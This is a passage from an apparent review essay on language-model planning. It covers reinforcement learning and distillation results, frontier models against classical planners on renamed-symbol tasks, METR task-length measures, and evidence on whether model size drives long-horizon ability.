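| Good and bad patterns in pretraining | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
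|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 26.1 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| 4 good, 8 bad | 15.2 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

Reinforcement learning made no difference to the model trained on good examples, helped the model trained on an even mixture, and helped the worst model only when it was trained on short tasks. On long tasks, the worst model almost never succeeded, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The teacher improved that model more than reinforcement learning did, because it provided a signal at every token.

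Neither method brought the models trained on bad data close to the one trained on good data. However, the later training was short, with only 75 updates in the runs that Men and colleagues examined most closely, so longer training might have closed more of the gap. The teacher also had to know the same recipes. A matching teacher raised the student's success on middle-length alchemy tasks from 13% to 42%, while a teacher that used different but equally valid recipes lowered it to 6%.

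In the map experiments, Tong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with GRPO did not beat the best result from ordinary fine-tuning, either on new maps or on longer routes. Its advantage was that it could continue for 20 passes through the data without harm, while fine-tuning for too long made the model overfit and get worse. They conclude that the data determined the limit and that reinforcement learning did not extend it.

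That conclusion holds for the routes they trained on, which were the same for both methods. They report no run in which the model was rewarded for longer routes. The fine-tuned model already got 77% of routes of 21 to 30 moves right, so it would have had plenty of successes to learn from at that length and could perhaps have then moved on to longer routes. This is worth testing because developers can choose harder tasks as a model improves.

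Another way to use more computation is to let the model try several times when it answers. Suppose a route has *m* choices and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is entirely right is

1 − (1 − q^m)^n

With *q* = 0.95 and 10 choices, one attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and ten attempts almost always include a success. With 90 choices, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and ten attempts 9%. Repeated attempts therefore help most when a single attempt already has a fair chance of success. Consistent with this, when Tong and colleagues took the shortest of ten routes, accuracy was higher but still fell steeply with length.

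A model that can go back has an advantage here because it can correct one bad choice and keep the good ones, but it has to learn to do so. In the crafting game, attempts that contained a wrong step and still succeeded were extremely rare, and Men and colleagues recommend adding examples of recovery from mistakes to the training data.

### Frontier models against a classical planner

The newest language models make long plans much better than earlier ones, which did badly for years, as these results might suggest. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, such as stacking blocks, running a lift and pushing boxes. The models received a formal description of each task and had one attempt at it, with no tools. A separate program checked every action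 in each plan.

They also made a second version of each task in which random strings replaced all the names, so that a block or a lift was no longer recognisable. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which is a program that searches for plans by following the formal rules. Corrêa and colleagues updated the study in 2026 with newer models:

| Version | Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with renamed symbols |
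|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| 2025 | LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| 2026 | Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

In 2025, the best language model matched the planner on tasks with ordinary names but did much worse than it when those names were replaced. In the 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planner with ordinary names and almost matched it on the renamed tasks. It solved 85 more of the renamed tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, so most of its improvement can't come from recognising familiar words. The tasks were also new, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions.

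Some of the plans in the 2025 version had more than 500 steps, all of which had to be valid. But a long plan doesn't always require looking far ahead. In the lift domain, a solver can collect and deliver one passenger at a time, so it never has to look far ahead, even in a plan with a thousand actions. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5 solved 35 of 45 lift tasks and 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, but only 7 of the Sokoban tasks when the names were replaced. In another domain, the agent has to collect spanners on the way to a gate where it will need them. GPT-5 solved all 45 of these tasks and LAMA only 15, perhaps because "pick up every spanner you pass" is a simple rule for a language model to find.

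The models also used far more computation than the planner, which ran on a single processor core. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks it solved than for those with ordinary names. It may have searched more to make up for the missing hints.

Results on other planning tests are worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models problems that took only 2 to 30 actions. The models failed most of the problems, often by choosing actions that weren't possible at that point. The most expensive ways of organising the reasoning cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. Performance seemed to depend mainly on the underlying model, so more computation at answer time helps only if the model can use it well.

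Agents, which use tools and see the results of their actions, can now carry out much longer tasks. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to new measurements by the evaluation group METR, described in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

METR's usual measure is the length of task that a model solves half the time. The timed tests without written reasoning use a similar measure, and both are equally hard to translate into lookahead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than going from 30 minutes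 to 5 hours. An agent can also run its code, see an error and fix it, so it often doesn't have to foresee the mistake.

### More than size has changed

Together, these results show that a model with a short hidden lookahead can still solve long problems by writing out the steps. They don't show that model size caused the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the training data, the reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at answer time may also have changed.

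Published training recipes show how many things change together. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models that were trained on records of agents at work before the main training ended, and later trained further on long tasks. The training also differed by model size. Long-task training made the small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so they got an extra stage of training to stop it.

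Reinforcement learning has probably contributed a lot where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, and reports that models lag on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Size alone would probably have produced more even improvement. An agent's performance also depends on the surrounding software, which can store notes, retry failed actions and restart the model. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds the software's contribution hard to separate from the model's and considers it an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

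Comparing related models on the same test gives better evidence about size. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests whether agents can find and combine tools from a very large collection. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 0%, 0.9% and 2.8% of the tasks, so a fourfold increase in size added less than three percentage points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved none and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion solved 19%, though those two also differ in version. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77%.

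In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that model size and written reasoning improve some parts of planning but not others. They tested models from three families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions, each about one part of a planning problem. A statistical analysis of the answers pointed to two separate abilities. One is working out which actions are possible and what they lead to. The other is working out what can be reached at all, and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

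In the model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two chances, one for each ability:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's two difficulties, and σ turns the difference between each ability and its matching difficulty into a probability. If the second factor is 0.1, the model can't get more than 10% of such questions right, however good it becomes at the first part.

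In tests by Huang and colleagues, larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning were better at identifying valid actions, but hardly better at showing that something can't be reached. Seven of eight models did no better when given files to record visited states, dead ends and states still to explore than they did with ordinary written reasoning. This is plausible because a model can check a single valid action locally, but has to rule out every possible route to show that something can't be reached. Huang and colleagues did not train the models to search, and none of the models was close in size to the strongest models of 2026. Their results therefore show what scaling did for ordinary open models, but not whether training on complete searches would make models better at showing that something can't be reached.
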